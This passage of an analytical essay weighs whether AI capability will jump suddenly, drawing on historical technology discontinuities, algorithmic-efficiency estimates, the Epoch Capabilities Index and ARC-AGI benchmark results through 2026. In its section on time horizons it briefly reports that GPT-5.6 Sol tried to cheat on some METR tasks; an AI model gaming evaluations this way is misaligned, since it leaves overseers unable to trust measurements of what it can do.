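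Christiano's reply also assumes that human developers will notice useful abilities that evolution failed to select for, which one critic has questioned. Language is useful only if there are both speakers and listeners, so an ape with a slight gift for it may have gained little, and a valuable ability could have gone unselected for a very long time. Human researchers can also overlook valuable ideas, as many did when they dismissed neural networks after the book *Perceptrons* (1969) described the limits of simple ones. The critic also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

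The critic adds that developers don't design the details of a neural network. They choose what to reward, and training determines the rest. If they can only reward tasks that are easy to measure, and hope that the resulting skills carry over to other tasks, their position is much like that of evolution, which selected for survival and produced the ability to do science as a side effect.

The critic thought all this justified only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff, which seems about right. Christiano gives a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the leap from apes to people, but it is weaker for abilities that developers don't know how to measure, and fluid abstraction may be one of them.

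### Patel's two forecasts

Continual learning is a useful test case because many people expect an ordinary AI company to develop it, perhaps soon. Patel's two 2025 essays on it seem to conflict. He wrote in June, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that solving it would bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models". He was thinking of copies of a model that pool what they learn at work, the idea he later put to Sutskever.

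In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel no longer expected runaway gains for the first company to make a breakthrough. He compared continual learning to the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. GPT-3 made that ability famous in 2020, but there was still plenty of progress to make five years later. He thought AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

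The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the June one was about what would follow once the problem was solved, and the December one was about how the solution would arrive. In December he still agreed that a sudden, complete solution would decide the contest between companies. The discontinuity he predicted in June was in the models' value, which can jump when a steadily improving ability becomes good enough for employers to rely on.

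In the December essay, he did not apply the gradual view to everything. He wrote that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, which would make it pointless to train them in one skill after another, or they won't, in which case AGI is not imminent. A weak version of on-the-job learning would fall between these two cases. For example, a model that needed a month to learn a firm's filing system would make some of that training unnecessary, but its developer would still have to pay for the rest.

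### The odds of a sudden breakthrough

Greenblatt is one of the few people in this dispute who have given probabilities. He puts about 3% on the most extreme scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. If he had to make a forecast, he would go slightly higher to give weight to the views of people who find this more likely. He gives about a 10% chance that a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress will happen before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that one will happen before extremely powerful superintelligence. He thinks people who work on AI safety tend to underrate this possibility.

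Greenblatt also counts the AI investment boom as evidence favoring the gradual view by about two to one. People who expected gradual progress predicted massive spending on AI before AGI, while those who expected a sudden arrival made almost no prediction about it. This evidence would lower the probability of a sudden arrival to 33% for someone who started at 50%, but only to about 82% for someone who started at 90%.

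In a separate discussion of the "cognitive capability overhang", a commenter who expects new methods to be weak at first gave a roughly 10% chance that a big algorithmic breakthrough would take AI from well below "very powerful" to that level within about a month. The commenter gave around 40%, with a good deal of uncertainty, to a milder scenario in which very powerful AI arrives while a method less than a year old is substantially speeding up progress, perhaps only briefly.

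These figures are personal judgements about different events. Greenblatt's minimum jump is two years, well short of the ten that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. The 40% scenario is closer to a change in the rate of progress than to a discontinuity. So someone who doubts large jumps can still think it quite likely that a new method will speed up progress near the end.

Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree less about how long a takeoff would last than their arguments suggest. Greenblatt expects it to last from about six months to a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance of a decade. Byrnes allows up to two years. A one-year takeoff would fit both estimates, but the two would still disagree about whether anyone had been using the new method before the takeoff began.

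## How earlier breakthroughs appeared in the trend lines

Greenblatt's probabilities are personal judgements, but the history of technology offers a rough check on them. AI Impacts looked for past inventions that brought at least ten years' worth of progress at once. The researchers drew candidates, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each, they looked for a measure with a usable record, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day.

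The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one jump of more than 10 years, and 15 contained at least one of more than 100. But some of the records have too few data points for a jump to be strong evidence of sudden progress. Estimates of European book production, for example, come once every 50 or 100 years, so it isn't surprising if one of them is a century ahead of the best-fitting curve. The researchers called a jump "robust" if it clearly broke with a well-formed trend. Twelve trends, or 32%, contained a robust jump of more than 100 years.

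The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps. They describe their results as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. If a stricter check confirmed only a third of those, as its author supposes, the share would be 8%.

These percentages cover the whole history of each technology, whereas the claim about AI concerns one moment. On average, a trend contained a robust 100-year jump about once in a thousand years, which suggests a chance of around 1% in any one decade. That is too low for a modern technology, because the average includes many uneventful centuries and most of the jumps came after 1800. AI Impacts also found that these jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend. That figure is more relevant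 for someone who already expects AI to reach human level and wants to know whether a jump will take it there, though the choice of trends inflates it too.

### What the large jumps had in common

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused robust jumps of more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, intercontinental missiles and a new superconductor.

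Some of these events happened when a gradually improving technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster step by step since 1903, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one of them could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the quickest passenger liner, so the record jumped. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships.

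Other jumps came in things that few people were trying to improve. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. Such a gun may have been feasible earlier, but it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, so it was mainly used to frighten people in Paris. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years.

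Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps worth at least ten years of progress, while other trends averaged 0.7. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job had two such jumps in total, both worth less than a century. This fits Christiano's view that investment smooths progress, because people invest in what they care about. But six trends is a very small sample, and Grace lists the effect of investment as an open question.

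Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the view that a technology advances gradually when people care a great deal about it and spend heavily on it. The energy released per kilogram of explosive had risen about fourfold in a thousand years, and nuclear weapons then raised it by a factor of more than 2,000. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to develop them, and they depended on a physical process that scientists had only just discovered.

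Superconductors are a closer match to the claim about AI. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. From 1911 onwards, researchers found materials that worked at higher temperatures, raising the record by about 0.4 degrees a year, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 a surprising ceramic reached about that limit, 26 years ahead of the trend. The next year a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. The new family of materials did start with a weak version, but that stage lasted only about a year.

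Progress after that discovery was also much faster than before. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, a change of speed coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this was a quick observation, but it suggests that jumps and changes of speed often have the same cause.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a ten-year jump. They were the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018 and the error rate in ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs. AlexNet, which won in 2012, clearly changed the field's methods more than it changed the ImageNet trend. It persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, but its score was only a few years ahead of the trend. This comparison is weak evidence because the trend covered just two years.

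### What the transformer added

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the design behind today's language models. It replaced the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that this change reduced the computing needed by a factor of 60. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network and found that the reduction depended on how good the model had to be. The transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 8 for a fairly poor model and 29 for a better one. At the amounts of computing in use in 2017, they estimated a factor of about 77.

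Whether the transformer's 60-fold saving counts as a jump depends on the ordinary rate of progress. One widely used estimate is that better algorithms halve the computing required every eight months. At that rate, the saving equals a little under four years of progress. But the eight-month figure may be misleading. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagines that developers adopted the transformer in 2018 and changed nothing else until 2025. If its advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as models became larger, the usual method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms had stayed the same.

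*Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarizes a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that most of the innovations they tested gave the same modest compute saving at every scale. Together, these innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10, and they accounted for less than 10% of the total improvement when the results were extended to the largest models of 2025. Most of the rest came from the transformer and the switch to the Chinchilla method of balancing model size and data.

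Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, come to less than a factor of 10. He allows a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the model for each token), less than 1.5 for five other well-known changes together, and perhaps 2 for everything else. At the resulting rate of about 30% a year, a 60-fold saving equals nearly 16 years of progress, well above the threshold for a moderate discontinuity. Both results are rough, because AI Impacts would use the rate before 2017, which these estimates don't provide.

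The transformer may therefore have been a sudden, large improvement in efficiency that caused no visible jump in capability. Much of its benefit came later, as developers trained larger models, so one invention helped produce years of apparently steady progress.

Byrnes attributes most of the remaining improvement to other sources. He points to nanochat, a program that trains a model about as good as GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 itself in 2019. He suggests this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the chips, and 8 from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, also argues that data explains a large share of what people call algorithmic progress, though it relies mainly on experience and gives no detailed evidence.

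These estimates are controversial. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year, and he knows far more about how leading models are trained than Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice, for instance when engineers restore efficiency lost by connecting more chips. A commenter on an earlier version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objects that Byrnes leaves out training with human feedback and training in reasoning. With either one, a small model can match a larger model trained without it, so one could count both as efficiency gains. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives much higher figures, but they measure the yearly fall in the computing needed to match what another model can already do. Latecomers can learn from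 the leaders' models, so those figures are weak evidence of how fast the leaders improve.

Byrnes takes this record as modest evidence that researchers usually come close to the best possible efficiency soon after they adopt a new approach, as he expects with a brain-like learner. The transformer fits that pattern fairly well, since its basic design has changed little. But turning it into a useful assistant still took years of growth in computing and data. Its history supports a sudden takeoff only if, as Byrnes believes, a brain-like learner would not need such growth.

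### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are the closest precedent for a breakthrough in handling novel problems. They write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and their developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The precedent is close because developers added this method to existing language models, it helped with problems those models had failed to solve, and researchers were already tracking capability with broad measures when it arrived.

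Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and o1-preview, released twelve weeks later, at 135.2. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

At the older rate, 5.2 points is about eight months of progress. Nearly three months separate the two releases, so by this comparison o1-preview was about five months early. At the newer rate, 5.2 points is about four months of progress, and the model was only six weeks early. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not hold the record, however, because Epoch AI lists Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, at 132.3. Starting from that model makes the step smaller, and two other choices make it larger:

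| Comparison | Months early at 8 points a year | Months early at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview | 5 | 1 |
| The same, with o1-preview at the top of its margin of error (139.7) | 12 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the full o1 of December 2024 (142.3) | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024 (132.3), to o1-preview | 1 | 1 month late |

Even the largest of these figures is about a tenth of a moderate discontinuity. To be ten years early at the older rate, o1-preview would have had to gain more than 80 points, but the gap between Phi-1.5, a small model from 2023, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the table, is only 69 points. The lead was also short. Epoch AI found that o1 stayed at the top for a little over three months, compared with about a year for GPT-4.

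AI Impacts wrote in 2018 that it would expect a jump around AGI more strongly if recent AI progress included a substantial discontinuity in a measure people had been trying to improve. The arrival of reasoning models was not such a discontinuity.

Reasoning models made a clearer difference to the rate of progress. The index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and the faster pace has lasted. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier, so the index is still rising by about 15 points a year.

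It is harder to say how much of the bend is due to reasoning training, which became public five months after the bend began. That start date is uncertain, though. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that its method for detecting acceleration looks for a single breakpoint, although real accelerations may be more gradual. A sudden jump in September could also lead the method to place the breakpoint in an earlier month.

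Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of them, the best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several things changed within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one change.

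Two models OpenAI released in the same week of April 2025 give a rough idea of the combined effect. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 137.4, and the reasoning model o3 scored 146.8. Growth from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.1 was about 9 points a year, close to the old rate, while growth from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3 was about 20. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the starting point, the figures are about 6 and 16. Reasoning and the changes that came with it could therefore explain most of the bend.

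The acceleration may not extend to every kind of work. The three measures that showed it depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers. The fourth, an index based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for this index, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

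A faster rate of progress can also be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small share of their computing, and predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning uses a large share. The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't show this slowdown yet.

### How a measure can create or hide a jump

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, completed in 1858, was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend in the time needed to send a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words. A message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so a measure of delivery time for long documents would have shown no progress. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram, but not clearly better than ordinary explosives in energy per dollar.

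How far a breakthrough appears to jump ahead also depends on the curve that researchers fit to the past. The ship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in warship size. But warships had been growing along a steeper curve, one that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

A similar dispute arose over language models. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected many tasks, including some arithmetic, on which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. If abilities can appear this suddenly, smooth progress in training gives little idea of what the next model will do.

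Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had produced most of these leaps. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The researchers found that over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods that were all-or-nothing or similarly abrupt. When they gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the curves became much smoother.

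Later work partly restored the original claim. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scoring. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, showed that after extra training on a task, smaller models began to do better than chance. In some cases, this let them predict when the same improvement would begin in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

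An all-or-nothing score can show when a system becomes useful, since a bank has no use for a transfer with four correct digits out of five. A score that gives partial credit is better for finding out whether the underlying ability improved suddenly. The claim about fluid abstraction is about that ability, so a leap on a single pass-or-fail test isn't enough to confirm it.

Broad indexes can mislead in the opposite direction. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so a large gain in one ability may barely move it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ because the size of a point depends on the assumptions of the statistical model that produces the scores. Researchers also design new benchmarks in response to what current AI models can do. The essay therefore suggests that the 2024 acceleration might appear in both the index and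 METR's time horizons because they share a measurement flaw. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

### Whether old trends can include a new method

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks existing trends are the best guide even if AGI needs a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he argues against people who think AGI must be far off because language models can't become AGI. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally important idea in about nine more years. Modern deep learning is about 16 years old, so he expects an idea as important as deep learning in about another 16.

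He also puts a 25% chance on waiting only three years for the first and five for the second. A simple formula reproduces these figures. If T years have passed since the last such idea, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

T ÷ (T + t)

The rule gives something a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has, and a 75% chance of lasting a third as long again. Three years is about a third of the transformer's age, so the chance of a successor within three years is 25%. The rule uses almost no information about AI, and Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers will make the next idea come sooner.

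He then argues that the new paradigm will probably continue the old trend. As long as larger language models keep improving, companies have little reason to risk a different approach. If progress stalls, they will spend a few months trying the alternatives they already know about, and capability will then resume rising "from wherever it left off", at the same rate.

One of his own examples, the reasoning methods of 2024, counts against the last part. He lists them among the discoveries that led to today's models, and the index rose nearly twice as fast after they arrived. He also says that companies could quickly give a new paradigm enough computing for models the size of a human brain, because they have already built the data centres. Computing on that scale wasn't available for the transformer until years after it was introduced, so a new paradigm's gains could come much closer together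 than the transformer's did.

A more general objection is that a past trend can't include the effects of a method nobody has found. In 1985, 75 years of data on superconductors contained no sign of the discoveries that would come in the next three years. But the trend in AI already includes the effects of several inventions that few people foresaw. Extending it assumes only that such inventions will keep arriving at about the same pace and with about the same effect.

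Assuming the trend will continue would be safe if hundreds of small discoveries had produced it, because their average effect would change slowly. It is less safe if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the efficiency gains came from a very few inventions whose effects grew with computing power. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats their finding as weak evidence against predicting future algorithmic progress from the past. Two or three large inventions are too few to predict the size of the next one.

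## What followed when scores on novel problems rose fast

Scores on all three ARC-AGI benchmarks have risen steeply since 2024. This allows a more direct test than the history of other inventions, which can only suggest how often jumps happen. If fluid abstraction is the one thing AI lacks, and these puzzles and games measure it, a broad jump in capability should have followed.

### The record

The first two benchmarks consist of grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed, so a model that finishes a game in far too many moves gets less credit.

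People can solve ARC-AGI tasks without special training. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, two testers scored 97% and 98% on unpublished ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and at least two members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize accepts record scores only on tasks it hasn't published, so models are less likely to have been trained on them.

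| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% |
| | December 2024 | o3 (preview version) | 75.7% |
| | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| | July 2025 | Grok 4 | 15.9% |
| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
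| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| | 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| | 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The table's ARC-AGI-3 scores stop at September because later scores may not be comparable with 62.7%. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a second way that gave 99.9%, and ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by model, shows that higher figure for GPT-6. The list also gives 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

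Each of the three rises came in more than one step. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI, xAI and Google all set records as scores rose. The o3 result on ARC-AGI-1 came closest to a single leap, but o1-preview had already more than tripled GPT-4o's score on that benchmark.

### What a percentage hides

A score that can't go above 100% makes steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a test has a few very easy puzzles, a few very hard ones and many in between. A solver that improves at a constant rate will solve a few puzzles at first, then many more within a short time, and then only a few more.

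Log-odds correct for much of this. For a score p, written as a fraction, the formula is

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 90% has 2.2, and a score of 10% has −2.2. Going from 1% to 10% is then a gain of 2.4, slightly more than going from 10% to 50%, although it is only 9 percentage points instead of 40.

| Benchmark | Change in best score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
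|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% to 15.9% | 12.9 | 1.8 |
| | 15.9% to 54.2% | 38.3 | 1.8 |
| | 54.2% to 84.6% | 30.4 | 1.5 |
| | 84.6% to 92.5% | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% to 1.5% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| | 1.5% to 7.78% | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| | 7.78% to 30.16% | 22.4 | 1.6 |
| | 30.16% to 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.4 |

Measured in log-odds, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose in four steps of similar size. The first two happened while the score was still too low for most people to notice, and in percentage points the score appears to shoot up starting in July. On ARC-AGI-2, a gain of 13 percentage points and a gain of 38 were equal in log-odds.

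Scores still rose fast. ARC-AGI-2 gained about 6 in log-odds over 14 months, and ARC-AGI-3 gained almost as much in a little over five months, so scores on the newer benchmark rose about two and a half times as fast. Log-odds can also mislead, because they stretch the two ends of the scale, where a little luck can look like a large gain. They also suit a pass rate better than a score based on the number of moves.

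Of the three benchmarks, only ARC-AGI-1 has a long earlier record. In its public competitions, which limited entrants to little computing power, the best score rose from about 20% in 2020 to 55.5% in late 2024, a gain of roughly 0.36 in log-odds a year. At that rate, o3's score of 75.7% came about two and a half years ahead of the trend. With 172 times as much computing, OpenAI reached 87.5%, nearly five years ahead. The comparison favors o3, which had far more computing than the competitions allowed, but even the larger lead is well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

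Scores on ARC-AGI-3 do look more like a sudden jump than a gradual rise. ARC Prize lists scores on this benchmark for 19 models released between July and November 2026. Ten scored below 11%, six scored above 96%, and only three fell in between. Some of this clustering comes from the percentage scale, because in log-odds the range from 11% to 96% covers little more than a third of the distance between the lowest score and the highest score below 100%. But fewer models fall in that range than one would expect from the scale alone.

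ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a likely reason. A leading model makes almost no progress in a game until it has worked out the rules, and then it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. A model that became modestly better at finding rules could therefore go from almost no progress to roughly human efficiency in dozens of games at once.

### Two ways to run the same test

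The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize designed its Standard harness to treat every company's model alike. It gives the model the game and carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history of long games.

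OpenAI had complained about the ordinary test before it released Astra. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. The model was like a chess player who forgets their plan each turn and has only brief notes to go on. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth.

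François Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports them along with the cost. By those criteria, 99.9% is a legitimate score, but it shouldn't be placed in the same series as results from the Standard harness.

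TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes scores from the two set-ups, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage did the same. It adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

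Even with the comparison corrected, Astra was much better than its predecessor in both test setups. In the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in less than two months. With the memory settings switched on, it rose from 38.3% to 99.9%, though the 38.3% is for the public games, which are easier by design. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the unpublished ones.

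Astra's parameters were the same in both set-ups, so the last 37 points depended on Astra keeping track of its earlier thinking, which engineers could enable by changing settings. This supports the idea that weakness on novel problems has several causes, some of them ordinary.

### What happened to broader measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index stayed on its existing trend, gaining 16 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Over the same period, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 15.9% to 95.0%, and the entire rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores took place. The index's gain was too small to include a jump worth two years of progress, the smallest that Greenblatt counts, which would have added about 30 points by itself.

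The index did begin to rise faster in 2024, but Epoch AI dates that change to April, eight months before o3's result.

A comparison between two OpenAI models points the same way. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary work on a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a gain of 0.3 in log-odds, about a ninth of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. Astra also needed about 40 minutes per task instead of Sol's 75, a real but not transformative improvement.

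Astra's gains extended beyond games. OpenAI reports that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematical problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. In both fields, as in the games, a computer can easily check whether an attempt has worked. Models have improved less in work that offers no such check. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% on ARC-AGI-3 in November, but Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that it scored only 54, on a scale from −100 to 100, in a test of whether models recall facts accurately and avoid making them up, though this was the best result of any model.

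Time horizons show no jump either, as far as anyone can tell. By METR's figures, the 50% horizon grew from about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose sharply in those months, but the horizon grew at roughly its existing pace of tenfold a year.

After that, the measurements are too uncertain to show whether capabilities jumped. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on some of the tasks, and METR (2026) got a horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an error range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. If the horizon grows tenfold a year, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals nearly 17 months of progress, so a jump of a year or more could go undetected.

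### Whether the ingredient has arrived

One could conclude that machines now have fluid abstraction and that it didn't cause a jump. The evidence that they have it is better than most sceptics would have predicted. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and used the median number of moves on each level as its human baseline. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than machines even after machines learned to finish the games.

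Astra also invented its own shorthand. In a game with parts that grow and shrink, its notes recorded each part's length, the position of each control and the order of the next few changes. ARC Prize concludes that the model can build a causal picture of an unfamiliar environment and reach goals there without instructions. It calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do.

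Chollet had used similar words in December 2024, when he called o3's result a step-function increase in capability. But he also said that o3 was not AGI and predicted that its score might fall below 30% on ARC-AGI-2. The released version scored 3.0%. The Epoch Capabilities Index did not jump after his announcement, so a similar announcement in 2026 may not mean a general leap.

If Astra really has the full capacity for fluid abstraction, the weak part of the argument for a jump is its second step, the claim that this capacity makes nearly every other skill easy to learn. If a learner of the kind Byrnes describes can master an unfamiliar game, it should also be able to master an unfamiliar job. But so far, Astra's results on computer work look like those of a better language model.

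However, ARC Prize's move counts don't account for the priors and earlier experience in Chollet's formula. Someone who had played ten thousand similar games would need few moves in the next one, and outsiders don't know what Astra practised on. The games are also tidy. Their rules never change, the same action always has the same result, and each has a definite goal.

For these reasons, ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. A near-perfect score on these games is too narrow a basis for that suggestion.

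### What targeted training and search can do

Another explanation for the rise in scores is that developers trained their systems on similar puzzles and let them try many solutions. The older benchmarks provide good evidence of both. The version of o3 that ARC Prize tested in December 2024 had trained on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. The version OpenAI released the following April scored only about 53% at its medium setting, though it also used less computing power.

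Training can raise scores even when nobody intends it to. Language models receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits, and ARC's software displays each digit in a particular colour. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark, so it had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. *ARC Prize 2025* describes this as a new form of contamination, which can raise scores even if the test puzzles stay secret. It also argues that today's reasoning models do well mainly where their training covered the relevant knowledge.

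Very small systems can score well on ARC-AGI-1 after specialised training. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated each puzzle as a pair of pictures. They trained image-processing networks from scratch on ARC puzzles, without any text, then trained them further on the examples in each test. The networks solved 60.4% of ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model that solved about 76% of the benchmark's public test puzzles. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on a single chip.

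That is about the same score that made o3 famous, although Cognizant used the public puzzles and ARC Prize tested o3 on unpublished ones. There is no reason to expect that Cognizant's model could learn bookkeeping. It solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that it had learned a lot about one family of puzzles and much less about finding rules in general. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence that a system has a general ability to handle novel problems.

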